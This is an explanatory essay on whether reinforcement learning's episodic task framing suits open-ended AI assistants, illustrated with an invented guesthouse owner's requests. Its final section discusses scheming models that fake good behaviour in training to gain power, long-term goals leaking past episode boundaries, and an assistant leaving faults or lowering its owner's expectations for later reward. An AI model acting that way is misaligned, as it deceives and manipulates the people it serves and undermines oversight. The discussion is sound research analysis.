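# Episodic Tasks and Open-Ended Assistance: Whether Reinforcement Learning's Notion of a Task Fits General-Purpose AI

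## What a reinforcement learning problem fixes in advance, and what an assistant is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Programs trained this way play chess and Go better than any human. Developers also use the method to train language-model assistants, the chatbots and software agents that answer questions, write code and handle correspondence. The rules of a game define success before learning begins, but an assistant gets its tasks one at a time from people who often have not fully decided what they want. Researchers disagree about how well a theory that assumes a given task fits that kind of work.

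### The loop and its vocabulary

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, distinguishes the *agent*, which learns and makes decisions, from the *environment*, which is everything outside the agent's control. Even a robot's own motors therefore usually count as part of the environment. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the present situation, and picks an *action*. One step later, the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy.

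The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A decision problem with this property is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. If the agent sees only part of the state, as a card player sees only some of the cards, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), and the agent has to use memory to compensate for what it can't see.

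What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, a total of the rewards. In the simplest version it is a plain sum up to a final step n:

G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + Rₙ

Chess fits this description. One game is one *episode*: it begins from a starting position, ends in a *terminal state* such as checkmate or a draw, and is scored on its own. The *reset* then puts the pieces back, and the next game starts the same way whoever won the last one. Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They advise against rewarding captures, since a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

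A cooling plant in a data centre has no checkmate. Bista (2026), in a newer textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, lists data-centre cooling among the *continuing tasks*, which have no terminal state. Here the plain sum breaks down. A controller that earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever has an infinite return, and so does one that earns 2. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay:

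G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

A constant reward of 1 at every step now adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The discount factor therefore also determines the *horizon*, or how many steps ahead rewards count. If a cooling controller acts every five minutes with γ at 0.99, a reward one day away has about 6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a week away has practically none.

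*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets up a problem of this kind for a commercial server room. The state consists of about 80 values, mostly sensor readings, collected every two to five minutes. Each action sets a fan speed and a valve opening for every cooling unit, or 22 numbers for a room with 11 units. The reward is a constant minus separately weighted penalties for fan power, open valves and air that is too warm. In 2,000 hours of trials in a working data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 per cent without breaching a safety limit.

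### What the designer settles before learning starts

The designer had to choose those weights, because nothing about a server room determines how many degrees of warming are acceptable to save a kilowatt-hour. An agent that could set this trade-off itself would be choosing its own task, which is why Sutton and Barto place the computation of the reward outside the agent. The designer also chooses the starting states, when an episode ends, and the set of tasks on which the system will train.

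Even for a well-understood machine, the reward can be hard to specify. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) took energy use as the natural score for two large building complexes. They found it very hard to elicit penalty values for breaches of the comfort and safety limits, so they treated the limits as separate constraints instead. Their controller still cut energy use by roughly 9 and 13 per cent at the two sites.

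Designers often choose the starting states and the end of an episode for convenience, although these look more like facts about the world than the reward does, and in chess they are. Luo and colleagues counted energy only up to a fixed number of steps ahead because facility managers find a finite horizon easier to understand than discounting. Sutton and Barto show that balancing a pole on a moving cart can be treated either as an episodic task, with a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, or as a continuing task, with a reward of −1 at each fall and discounting. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a study of simulated robots, describes episodes and resets as "accessory components" that speed up learning and lie outside the core problem.

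In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) consider episodes suitable when a reset is possible, the designer can define the conditions for it beforehand, and rewards after the reset do not matter. A video game meets all three conditions, but managing warehouse stock fails the first because past orders cannot be undone.

A chess program has one task. A designer who wants a single system to do several things collects the tasks, often as a *task distribution*, a probability distribution over tasks. Training draws tasks from this distribution and averages performance over it. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines *multi-task* reinforcement learning as having a fixed and known set of tasks.

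### A month of requests

Now take an invented case. The owner of a small guesthouse has an AI assistant with access to her email, her calendar and the code of her booking site. Over a month she sends it dozens of messages, among them these:

- (a) Fix the bug in the booking site.
- (b) Draft a reply to this complaint.
- (c) Do the same for the others.
- (d) Tell me if the supplier has not answered by Friday.

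Request (a) could almost come from a reinforcement learning benchmark. Say the site sells the same room twice when two guests pay at the same moment. The starting state is the faulty code, the actions are edits and test runs, and the episode ends when the assistant hands in its fix. A test that sends two bookings at once can pay 1 if only one goes through and 0 otherwise. Even the reset is cheap, because anyone can restore the old code as often as training needs it. (The test might still miss some other fault that the owner would mind, but she would probably accept it as a fair first check.)

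Request (b) ends just as clearly, with a draft, but no test separates a good draft from a bad one. The owner may want a warm apology or a firm defence of her refund policy, and she may not know which until she has read a draft. So the reward has to come from someone's judgement or from later events. Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish these sources in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay arguing that future systems will learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. They say that a rater who scores advice before anyone has acted on it is prejudging it, and they call a reward *grounded* if it measures consequences. For the complaint, a grounded reward might be whether the guest books again. The rater's score and the grounded reward can conflict, and the owner may care about something that neither captures, such as not sounding like a hotel chain.

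The six words of (c) mean very little by themselves. "The others" might be the remaining complaints in the inbox, or the other guests who lost a room to the bug. "The same" might refer to the tone, the discount offered, or the practice of drafting without sending. If the owner rewrote half of the reply in (b) before it went out, the assistant should copy her version. To meet Sutton and Barto's requirement, the state must include the earlier exchange, her edits and the inbox. A reset after (b) would erase what (c) refers to.

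In (d), the owner wants nothing done immediately. The assistant has to watch the mail for several days while handling other requests, and tell her only if nothing has arrived. It should also drop the matter if she mentions on Wednesday that she has phoned the supplier. The duty outlasts the conversation in which she gave it. If an episode ends when the assistant replies to a message, the reward can reflect its promise to watch the mail but not whether it does so.

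How the assistant handles one request also affects later ones. A careless fix in (a) leads to complaints the next week, and good replies in (b) may lead the owner to hand over more of her correspondence. She could not have listed the month's requests on the first day, because many of them did not exist yet.

### Three claims about the mismatch

Does a formulation that starts from a given task fit this kind of work? Silver and Sutton, who are among reinforcement learning's strongest advocates, write that earlier agents mastered closed problems with one precisely defined reward but did not extend this success to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. They also grant that pursuing a single reward does not, on the surface, look like a way to build general-purpose AI that users can steer, but they expect reinforcement learning to produce it. Much of the argument about whether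 they are right conflates three claims that need quite different evidence.

The boldest claim, that the formalism cannot represent the owner's month at all, is hard to defend for most of the month. The owner can be part of the environment, the state can be the whole history of messages and events, and the month can be a stretch of one continuing task. Sutton and Barto allow steps of any length, states built from memory, and actions as large as deciding whether to go to graduate school. Pan and colleagues give a still more permissive version, in which the states, actions, rewards and transition rules may all change over time.

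The remaining part of the claim is an objection to the reward. Sutton and Barto base their approach on the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Someone might deny that one number can capture what the owner wants, or that there is any settled fact for it to represent while she is still making up her mind about the complaint. Giving the agent a better memory would not answer either objection.

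A more modest claim is that the formalism can express the stream, but that expressing it this way does not help anyone build the assistant. Sutton and Barto allow for this when they write that their framework may not be enough to represent all such problems "usefully". One basic way to estimate how good a state is is to average the returns that followed each visit to it. When the state is the entire history, no state ever recurs, so there are no repeated visits to average over. The learner then has to generalize from similar histories, and the formalism by itself does not settle which histories are similar. The reward has the same weakness, since "the owner is satisfied" can be named as the reward without giving a programmer anything to compute. Researchers seem to run into these difficulties too. According to Pan and colleagues, practical benchmarks often replace the version in which everything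 may change with a sequence of separate tasks, each of them stable while it lasts.

Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. If a user asked for help with Spanish, the reward would be based on her exam results, and her reported satisfaction would be used to correct the network when it picked the wrong signals. They sketch this idea but report no experiment. If it works, the reinforcement learning formalism still applies, but most of the difficulty is now in getting the network to infer what the user meant.

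The remaining claim is that, whatever the mathematics permits, developers train assistants in ways that leave out parts of the stream. Silver and Sutton made this claim in April 2025, when they described language-based AI as focused on short episodes, with little or nothing carried from one to the next and the agent aiming only at outcomes within the current one. They see this as a reason to do more reinforcement learning, over longer stretches. A person can therefore accept the claim about practice and still think the formalism entirely adequate. Whether the claim is true also depends on how particular companies train particular systems, which can change within months.

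The claims have different implications for request (d). A POMDP that includes the inbox and the calendar can easily express it, with a reward on Friday. The usefulness of that formulation depends on whether anyone can specify a reward that also covers Wednesday's phone call and the many other ways the duty might lapse. A developer who ends each training episode at the reply leaves the duty out altogether, though the definition of an MDP doesn't require episodes to end there.

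## Episodes, endless tasks and what a reset removes

The best action can depend on where an episode ends. In another invented case, the guesthouse owner sends her assistant one request after another to change the booking site. On the first request, the assistant can make a quick fix, which earns a reward of 1. A thorough fix takes longer and earns only 0.8, but it tidies the surrounding code, so each of the next five requests earns an extra 0.1. Which fix is better depends on how the designer adds up the rewards, and reinforcement learning has three standard ways of doing that.

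### Three ways to add up the same rewards

The plain sum counts every reward in the episode equally. In an episode of three requests, the thorough fix gives up 0.2 and gains 0.1 twice, so it ties with the quick one. It scores higher only in episodes of at least four requests, and its lead stays at 0.3 from six requests on because further requests add no benefit.

If the assistant has the same choice at every request and the benefits add up, the way to maximize the plain sum over a ten-request episode is to be thorough on the first seven requests, take either approach on the eighth, and make quick fixes on the last two. The owner would see the quality of the work drop shortly before the end of each episode, for reasons unrelated to her site.

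The discounted sum multiplies each reward by γ for every request of delay. The thorough fix on the first request then wins if

γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ > 2

which is true once γ exceeds about 0.71. This number has a natural reading. Suppose that after each request there is a 29 per cent chance that the owner stops using the assistant. A reward k requests away then arrives with probability 0.71 to the power k, and the expected plain sum equals the discounted sum with γ at 0.71. Read this way, a discounted task is an episode with a random end.

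The remaining score is the *average reward* per step in the long run:

r = the limit of (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n as n grows without end

An assistant that always makes quick fixes averages 1.0. One that is always thorough averages 1.3, because it earns 0.8 for each request plus 0.1 from each of the five fixes before it. It earns less on the first few requests (0.8, then 0.9, and so on), but these don't affect the average over an endless run. A single thorough fix on the first request doesn't affect it either, because the net gain of 0.3 is divided by an unlimited number of requests. Average reward can therefore rank lasting habits, but it can't distinguish between two assistants that differ in only one choice.

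The right score depends on how long the owner plans to keep the booking site, which can't be determined from its code. She has reason to pay for a thorough fix if she means to keep the site for years, but not if she plans to replace it after two more requests. Where an episode ends is therefore part of what she wants, just as the rewards are. A designer who ends episodes early to speed up learning may be making that decision for her without noticing.

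### Discounting when there is no end

Designers usually discount the rewards in continuing tasks. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that this practice is mistaken for large problems. (Sutton, of the textbook, is one of the co-authors.)

The argument starts from the usual definition of the best policy as the one with the highest discounted return from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every possible policy, for instance with a table that lists an action for each state. Real problems have far too many states for a table, so designers use *function approximation* instead, typically a neural network that generalizes across similar states and can represent only some of the possible policies. Among those, one policy will usually do better from some states and another from others, so no policy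 meets the definition.

Sutton and Barto show that the discount factor stops affecting how policies rank if the score is repaired by averaging each policy's discounted return over all states, weighted by the share of time the policy spends in each. In an endless run, each reward counts in full in the return from its own step, multiplied by γ in the return from the step before, by γ² in the return from the step before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every reward, so the repaired score is the average reward times that constant. With γ at 0.5, the always-thorough assistant scores 2.6 and the always-quick one 2.0, which is twice their average rewards of 1.3 and 1.0 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

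Common algorithms instead pick the action with the highest discounted return from each state. With γ at 0.5, a thorough fix lowers the immediate reward by 0.2 and adds a little under 0.1 in discounted later reward, so the assistant always makes a quick fix and earns 1.0 per request when it could have earned 1.3. Naik and colleagues make the same point with an agent that can take a reward of 1 at once or a reward of 2 after five steps, and whose choice switches as γ rises. For such algorithms, they write, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

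A high enough γ would remove the conflict. Every finite MDP has a critical value above which the best discounted policy also maximizes average reward. In the booking-site example this value is the 0.71 found above, which is easy to calculate only because the duration of the benefit is given. The designer of a real system seldom knows that in advance, and setting γ very close to 1 to be safe makes most of the algorithms unstable.

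Discounting can even keep an agent from a goal it could easily reach. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent on a line of positions from 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. A step from position x costs x + 1, and costs end at the goal. Walking from 0 to the goal therefore costs 15 in total, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total cost of staying is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, staying costs 10 and walking costs about 11.4, so the agent never leaves. Walking becomes the better choice only when the discount factor exceeds roughly 0.92.

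Average reward avoids these problems, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) renews the case for it in continuing tasks. But in their conference slides *Reinforcement Learning in the Continuing Setting*, Naik, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reported that there was still little practical experience with it on large problems.

The standard theory of average reward also assumes that an early decision can have only a temporary effect. An assistant that deletes the only copy of the booking records breaks this assumption. Even where the assumption holds, a year of bad work followed by endless good work gets the same average as good work from the start, and a guesthouse owner would not consider the two equal. Discounting gives the first year some weight, and the discounted sum is a reasonable score if γ reflects a real chance that the work will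 stop. The objection by Naik and colleagues is strongest when the work does continue indefinitely and the designer chose γ to keep the sum finite.

### One notation, and the two parts of a boundary

Sutton and Barto cover episodic and continuing tasks with one formula by adding an *absorbing state*. The agent enters it when the episode ends, never leaves, and receives a reward of 0 at every step. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 followed by endless zeros add up to 3, the same total as the first three steps alone. But the agent cannot start another episode until something outside the model returns it to the start.

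White (2016), in *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning*, does without the extra state by letting the discount factor differ from one transition to the next:

G = R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + γ₁γ₂γ₃R₄ + …

Here γ₁ belongs to the first transition, γ₂ to the second, and so on. If any of them is 0, every later term is multiplied by 0 and disappears. White illustrates this with a chain of three states in which the agent can go left or right and each step has a reward of −1. Going right from the third state ends the episode and takes the agent back to the first state. That transition has a discount of 0, and all the others have a discount of 1. The shortest run from the first state has a return of −3, as it would with an absorbing state, but the agent is back at the start and can continue. A continuing task uses the same formula with no discounts of 0.

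The discount of 0 has to be attached to the transition rather than to a state. If the designer gave the first state a discount of 0, an agent that stepped left from the second state to the first would also appear to have finished, with a return of −1, although it had only walked backwards.

A boundary can also be partial. White tested this in a simulated taxi task in which most steps give a reward of −1, turns carry a slightly larger penalty, and the extra penalty for turning doubles once a passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at the pick-up, the taxi minimized turns on the way to the passenger but then had to make more heavily penalized turns afterwards, for a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pick-up and 0.99 elsewhere, the later penalties counted enough that the taxi arrived facing a better direction, and the total improved to −7.7. A constant discount should in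 theory have led to the same route, but rounding errors produced a worse one. So a partial boundary in a good place can help the agent learn, even when the designer cares about the whole trip.

White's chain also shows that an ordinary episode boundary does two things. The zero discount stops later rewards from counting towards earlier actions, and the jump back to the first state resets the world. A designer can use either without the other. Scoring each of the owner's requests separately stops later rewards from counting towards earlier actions, but leaves the booking site as the last fix left it. If someone carries a robot back to its starting point every time it reaches a goal, and its score is the average over an endless series of trips, its position is reset but later rewards still count.

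Georgiev and colleagues compare that endlessly returning robot with one that makes the trip once and stops, and find that the best route can differ between the two. In the endless version the robot gets a bonus at each arrival, which favours short routes. Suppose the bonus is 10, one route takes four steps with a total penalty of 4, and another takes two steps with a total penalty of 5. For a single trip the four-step route is better. Over an endless series it nets 1.5 per step, while the two-step route nets 2.5. If the bonus is too small, the robot may do best by circling in a low-penalty area and never arriving. An assistant scored on average reward per minute would have a similar incentive to hurry.

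### What a reset makes easy and what it erases

Researchers mostly use resets because they make learning easier. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that resets let a learner make many attempts from the same controlled starting conditions, and that the boundary between episodes can signal when to store what it has learned or switch to different behaviour. Without resets, experience arrives as one drifting stream in which each moment resembles the last, and the learner generally cannot return to an earlier situation to try again.

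The same resets can refill exhausted resources, undo changes to the environment and move the agent out of a bad position. Each of these breaks the link between an action and its later effects. If the booking site returned to its original code after every request, a thorough fix would not help with the next five requests, whatever the discount factor. Resets can also erase information that becomes useful only later. A guest's allergy, mentioned in the first week, may matter when she books again in the fourth. If the agent does not know that a reset has happened, a stable world can look inconsistent, because a resource it used up is available again.

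Benchmarks with frequent resets may therefore make the methods that do well on them look better than they are. In their 2021 slides, Naik, Abbas and colleagues found no continuing problems in six popular collections of test problems. Some of the problems would naturally go on for ever, but a time limit had turned them into episodes. The slides also cite an experiment in which two widely used algorithms, DQN and PPO, failed in Jelly Bean World, a simulated environment without resets. The results of another experiment they cite suggest that resets hide how hard it is to explore.

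It is easy to run together several things that an endless stream might lack. Meinert and colleagues separate three conditions, none of which implies the others:

- *Task-free*: nobody gives the system labels that identify the current task or signals that mark where one task ends and the next begins.
- *Non-episodic*: the system has one uninterrupted lifetime, and no reset erases the consequences of what it did earlier.
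- *Online*: the system goes on learning while it is in use.

An instruction does not violate the first condition if it conveys a desired outcome without revealing an externally defined task label or boundary. It can then be an ordinary event in the stream. When the owner asks for a draft reply, the assistant learns what she wants much as it learns that an email has arrived. In practice the distinction is less clear, because each new message looks like a natural place to begin a new task. But "do the same for the others" continues old work, and a message about a phone call to the supplier cancels some of it, so the assistant has to work out for itself where one job ends.

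The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Meinert and colleagues count changes to memory as learning, as well as changes to the network's parameters, provided that new evidence can keep influencing behaviour. By that definition, an assistant with a frozen network is learning online if it keeps notes on the owner's preferences and uses them.

At least two systems have met all three conditions on a small scale. In an experiment by Anand and Precup, described by Meinert and colleagues, an agent learned during a single uninterrupted run in Jelly Bean World while the rewards changed on a schedule it could not see. LiSP controlled simulated walking robots without resets as their target speeds changed, though it started with a dataset and a known reward function. A third system, 3RL, does not meet all three conditions. It infers the current task from recent experience without a label,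 but its training stores data from the current task separately from older data, and its environments have ordinary resets. None of these experiments comes close to the variety of tasks in a month of office work.

Meinert and colleagues also propose that a boundary matters only if the system depends on the signal marking it, or if the accompanying reset restores an earlier state, allows repeated sampling or wipes out consequences. A log that divides the owner's month into four numbered weeks meets none of these conditions, so calling the weeks episodes would change nothing.

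### Learning that does not stop at a solution

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that researchers tend to treat learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which learning can stop. For example, a backgammon program plays a vast number of games, reaches the best play it can find, and has nothing left to learn. The MDP encourages this view because every MDP has at least one optimal policy to find. They want the field to also study learning as *adaptation*, in which an agent keeps improving without reaching a final answer.

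They acknowledge that without a solution to aim at, it's unclear how to evaluate an agent, or whether standard measures such as *regret* still apply. Regret is the reward a learner misses compared with the best policy. They leave these questions open, so for now their alternative is a research direction rather than a competing theory.

It also departs less from the formalism than it first appears to, because a fixed policy can take the entire history as its input. Such a policy could discover in the first week that the owner likes warm apologies and write them from the second week on, without any change to its underlying rule. In theory, then, adapting to the owner only requires carrying out a solution that someone found beforehand. The complaint applies better to practice. Designers are unlikely to find a policy before deployment that handles every change the owner's business might go through,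 so the system has to keep learning afterward.

Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about long streams. They imagine a health agent that tracks a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices for many months and adjusts its advice to long-term trends, and a language tutor that works with one student for years. A step that brings no immediate benefit, or even some harm, can still be right if it contributes to later success. The thorough fix is a small example of this. They also believe that current technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for such agents.

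Yet their examples also show why such agents are hard to train. If a health plan takes six months to show a result, each user supplies two results a year, while a coding agent with a test suite can collect thousands in an afternoon. Silver and Sutton would use earlier signals, such as heart rate, as rewards, but this helps only as far as those signals track the user's real aim.

### Rewriting the stream as episodes

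Someone content with the episodic formulation can reply that any stream can be rewritten as episodes. The designer can treat the whole month as one long episode, or treat each request as an episode and give the agent the full history at its start. In the second case, the task is always to act well now, given that history.

Treating the month as one long episode doesn't limit what can be expressed, because the month can be written as a stretch of one continuing task, and setting the discount to zero on its last day turns that stretch into an episode. But Naik and colleagues describe tasks with extremely long episodes as "episodic in name only", and such episodes do lack most of what made short ones attractive.

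One loss is repeated samples. Estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly 400 independent trials. That may take an afternoon for bug fixes, but more than thirty years for month-long episodes with a single owner. A company with many customers can run 400 such months in parallel, but the result is an average over 400 businesses, which may be a poor guide to what this owner wants.

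Without resets, an assistant may also be unable to recover from its mistakes. Suppose it has to move the booking records to a new system and finds two commands, one that moves the records and one that permanently erases them, with nothing to show which is which. With resets, the assistant can try one and learn which command to use from then on. Without them, it has an even chance of erasing the records. No learning rule can improve those odds, because any rule that favours the right command in this world favours the wrong one in a world where the two are swapped. A theory that guarantees good results without resets therefore has to exclude such traps or assume that the agent knows something about them beforehand.

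People avoid many traps that they have never fallen into. Governments, for example, know to avoid nuclear war without first fighting one. An assistant might likewise know to make a backup or ask the owner before running an unfamiliar command. Prior knowledge and reasoning can therefore provide much of the protection that resets do, but the assistant does not gain that protection through trial and error in the stream itself.

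The other rewriting treats each request as a short round with its own score, which keeps samples plentiful. The agent remembers everything, and the world carries over from round to round. But if the score stops at the end of the round, it leaves out later effects. A quick fix then adds 1 and a thorough fix adds 0.8, however much history the agent can see, so it makes the quick fix every time and averages 1.0. The designer could add 0.5 to the score of a thorough fix to account for its later benefits, but she would have to learn that figure from longer runs, which are scarce.

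This rewriting also assumes that the agent treats the rounds separately. In Arbital's *Problem*, a page from his writings on AI control, the researcher Paul Christiano grants that this assumption seems optimistic. Whether trained systems satisfy it depends on their training and cannot be determined from the notation.

Both rewritings weaken statistical guarantees. The usual bounds on a learner's performance require many independent examples from the same source. Month-long plans provide too few examples, while short rounds provide enough but aren't independent, because each history includes the results of the agent's earlier choices. For example, if an assistant annoys its owner in the first week, that annoyance affects the later examples.

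Weaker guarantees are available for a stream without resets. One approach borrows from *bandit problems*, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, and treats whole policies as the options. The agent follows one policy for about the length of its horizon, records the reward and may then switch to another without a reset. Given enough time, it does nearly as well from a typical moment onwards as it would have done by switching to the best of its policies at that moment. The time this takes is a serious limitation for an owner who needs good work in the first week. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the comparison starts from whatever state the agent has already brought about. If the assistant erased the booking records in March, its work in April is compared with the best that any of its policies could do for a guesthouse without records.

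## Whether a system trained in episodes cares only about the episode

Suppose the guesthouse owner rates each of her assistant's replies, and the developer treats each rating as the whole reward for one episode. If the assistant cares only about the current rating, it has no reason to leave a small fault in the booking site so that next week's repair will be easy, or to lower the owner's expectations. An assistant that also cares about later ratings could have a reason to do both. Short episodes are therefore attractive for safety as well as convenience, if training in episodes produces a system that treats them separately.

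### Christiano's problem

On his Arbital page, Christiano asks whether someone with a good algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning could use it to build an AI that is both safe and useful, a question that depends on this assumption. He judges the algorithm against a fixed policy X, such as how a particular person would act. The learner's regret is its total shortfall against X, rather than against the best policy, over a series of episodes. The learner is *competitive* with X if its regret is small whatever the sequence of episodes, and "human-level" means competitive with a particular human. If an experienced bookkeeper would earn a total reward of 900 over a thousand episodes and the learner earns 860, its regret is 40, much of which probably built up early on.

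Christiano calls the existence of such a learner "almost a non-assumption", because any algorithm that performs well in the real world, across a range of environments, could presumably also perform well in a series of episodes. So if people can build powerful AI, they can probably build one. He thinks they do not know how to build an equally effective agent that would use its resources and influence as its owners would like.

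The clause about treating episodes separately assumes much more, and it does not follow from the definition of regret. Regret adds up the reward from all episodes, so a learner that gave up 1 unit of reward in this episode to gain 10 in the next would look better, if its actions could affect the next episode. Christiano therefore has to add that the learner maximizes each episode independently. He thinks the episodic problem is easier, and he notes that a designer can often enforce the separation crudely by resetting the learner itself between episodes. That would clear the assistant's memory after each of the owner's requests, but it would not undo the changes to her site.

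### The unit a designer names and the span that training reaches

Calling something an episode doesn't make a model treat it as one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, by distinguishing two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, ending with a reward, that the designer has chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action for which training actively punishes the model if it fails to optimize the results within that period.

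The second kind, the incentivized episode, has an upper limit. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happened later could affect any update to the model. It may be much shorter, but finding out requires a close look at the training process. For example, language models learn to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and someone might call each prediction an episode. As Carlsmith understands it, however, training also shapes the model's computation at one token to help with later tokens, so the incentivized episode would be longer than a single prediction.

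A model's goal may extend beyond the period that training pressures it to optimize over, even when the designer knows how long that period is. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It might learn that goal, or it might learn to maximize gold coins over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward, and training might settle on the second because it is simpler. In that case, the incentivized episode is still ten minutes long, because no coin collected later ever influenced an update, but the model's goal has no time limit. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan on a scale of trillions.

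The model may also have no single goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward or something close to it, systems that seek something they could achieve once deployed, and systems with a mix of other motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. All three kinds of system could score well in training.

A harder case for Carlsmith's definition is a company that wants its model to pursue long-term profit and rewards it today for actions that look likely to bring such profit. If the company judges well, the model may get the most reward by aiming at long-term profit. Carlsmith admits that it is natural to say training directly pushes the model towards the long-term goal here. He still places the goal beyond the episode, because training is affected only by someone's prediction of the later profits and not by the profits themselves.

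A commenter on Carlsmith's post argues that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused. Carlsmith writes that designers can know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything after the incentivized episode. The commenter replies that a definition can settle only which events cause the updates, not what those updates encourage. If researchers had superb tools for reading a model's internal workings and rewarded any sign that it cared about next year, it would be odd to deny that this training pushed the model towards a long-term goal, even though every reward arrived within minutes. The commenter would rename the concept the *incentivizing* episode. On this view, whether training encourages a model to care about the future depends on how reliably such caring goes together with high reward now.

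The new name seems safer. Carlsmith concedes that a long-term goal can sometimes earn more reward than a short-term one, and that a precise definition is hard, so the two are closer than the word "confused" suggests. But a developer who trains an assistant on ten-minute tasks can't conclude from their length alone that it cares about nothing that happens after they end.

### A game against one's own past choice

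Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small test of whether a boundary holds. An agent chooses again and again between cooperating and defecting, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the other player is the agent itself one step earlier. It can't see what it chose last time. Its reward depends on both choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
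|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The experimenters set the discount factor to 0, so each step is scored as its own episode, although each choice still affects the next step's reward. An agent that attends only to the current step should defect, so cooperation indicates that effects across episodes are influencing its behavior.

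REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely when high reward follows it, almost always learned to defect. The experimenters then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often learned to cooperate, even though each still had a discount factor of 0 and the rewards were the same.

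The copying explains the difference, because it ranks the learners by their reward at the last step before each round. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0 at that step, and a habitual defector gets −0.5, so the cooperator is more likely to survive. A cooperator that switches to defecting gets 0.5 once, but −0.5 from then on. The selection can therefore favour behaviour whose benefit arrives too late for any of the learners to take into account. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer learning process that maximized the total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

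Population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of a single step, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. The other part is that an agent's current and previous actions are correlated. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

The same correlation can mislead an algorithm that involves no copying. Q-learning, in the form used here, keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. Nine times out of ten it picks the action with the higher average, and otherwise it picks at random. If the two rows of the table came up equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would defect. But when an agent mostly repeats its previous action, each action usually falls in the same row, so cooperating mostly earns 0 and defecting mostly earns −0.5. In 10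 of 30 runs, the two averages settled close together, at about −0.07, and the agent kept cooperating most of the time.

For those runs, the experimenters gave the agent an artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5 and made the first step follow a cooperation. Without this contrived start, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning result therefore proves that a leak is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

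Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which keeps moving the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's cooperation benefits another. This mostly worked in the game, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. They also tested it in a simulated news service, where each recommendation changed what the simulated readers liked and how often they came back. Population-based training predicted clicks better than ordinary training but also changed the readers more, and swapping did little to reduce this effect. Krueger and colleagues think the method is poorly suited to the news service because the copies become so different that each calls for different behaviour.

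All of this happened in toy environments, but the leak was caused by selection among trained systems, which is ordinary in practice. A developer might train twenty versions of an assistant on single requests and release the version with the most returning customers. The training algorithm optimizes only within each request, but the selection rewards whatever brings people back. Carlsmith expects this kind of outer selection to exert much weaker pressure than the training updates, which seems right when there are few rounds of selection. Krueger and colleagues got their strongest effects with frequent copying and many learners.

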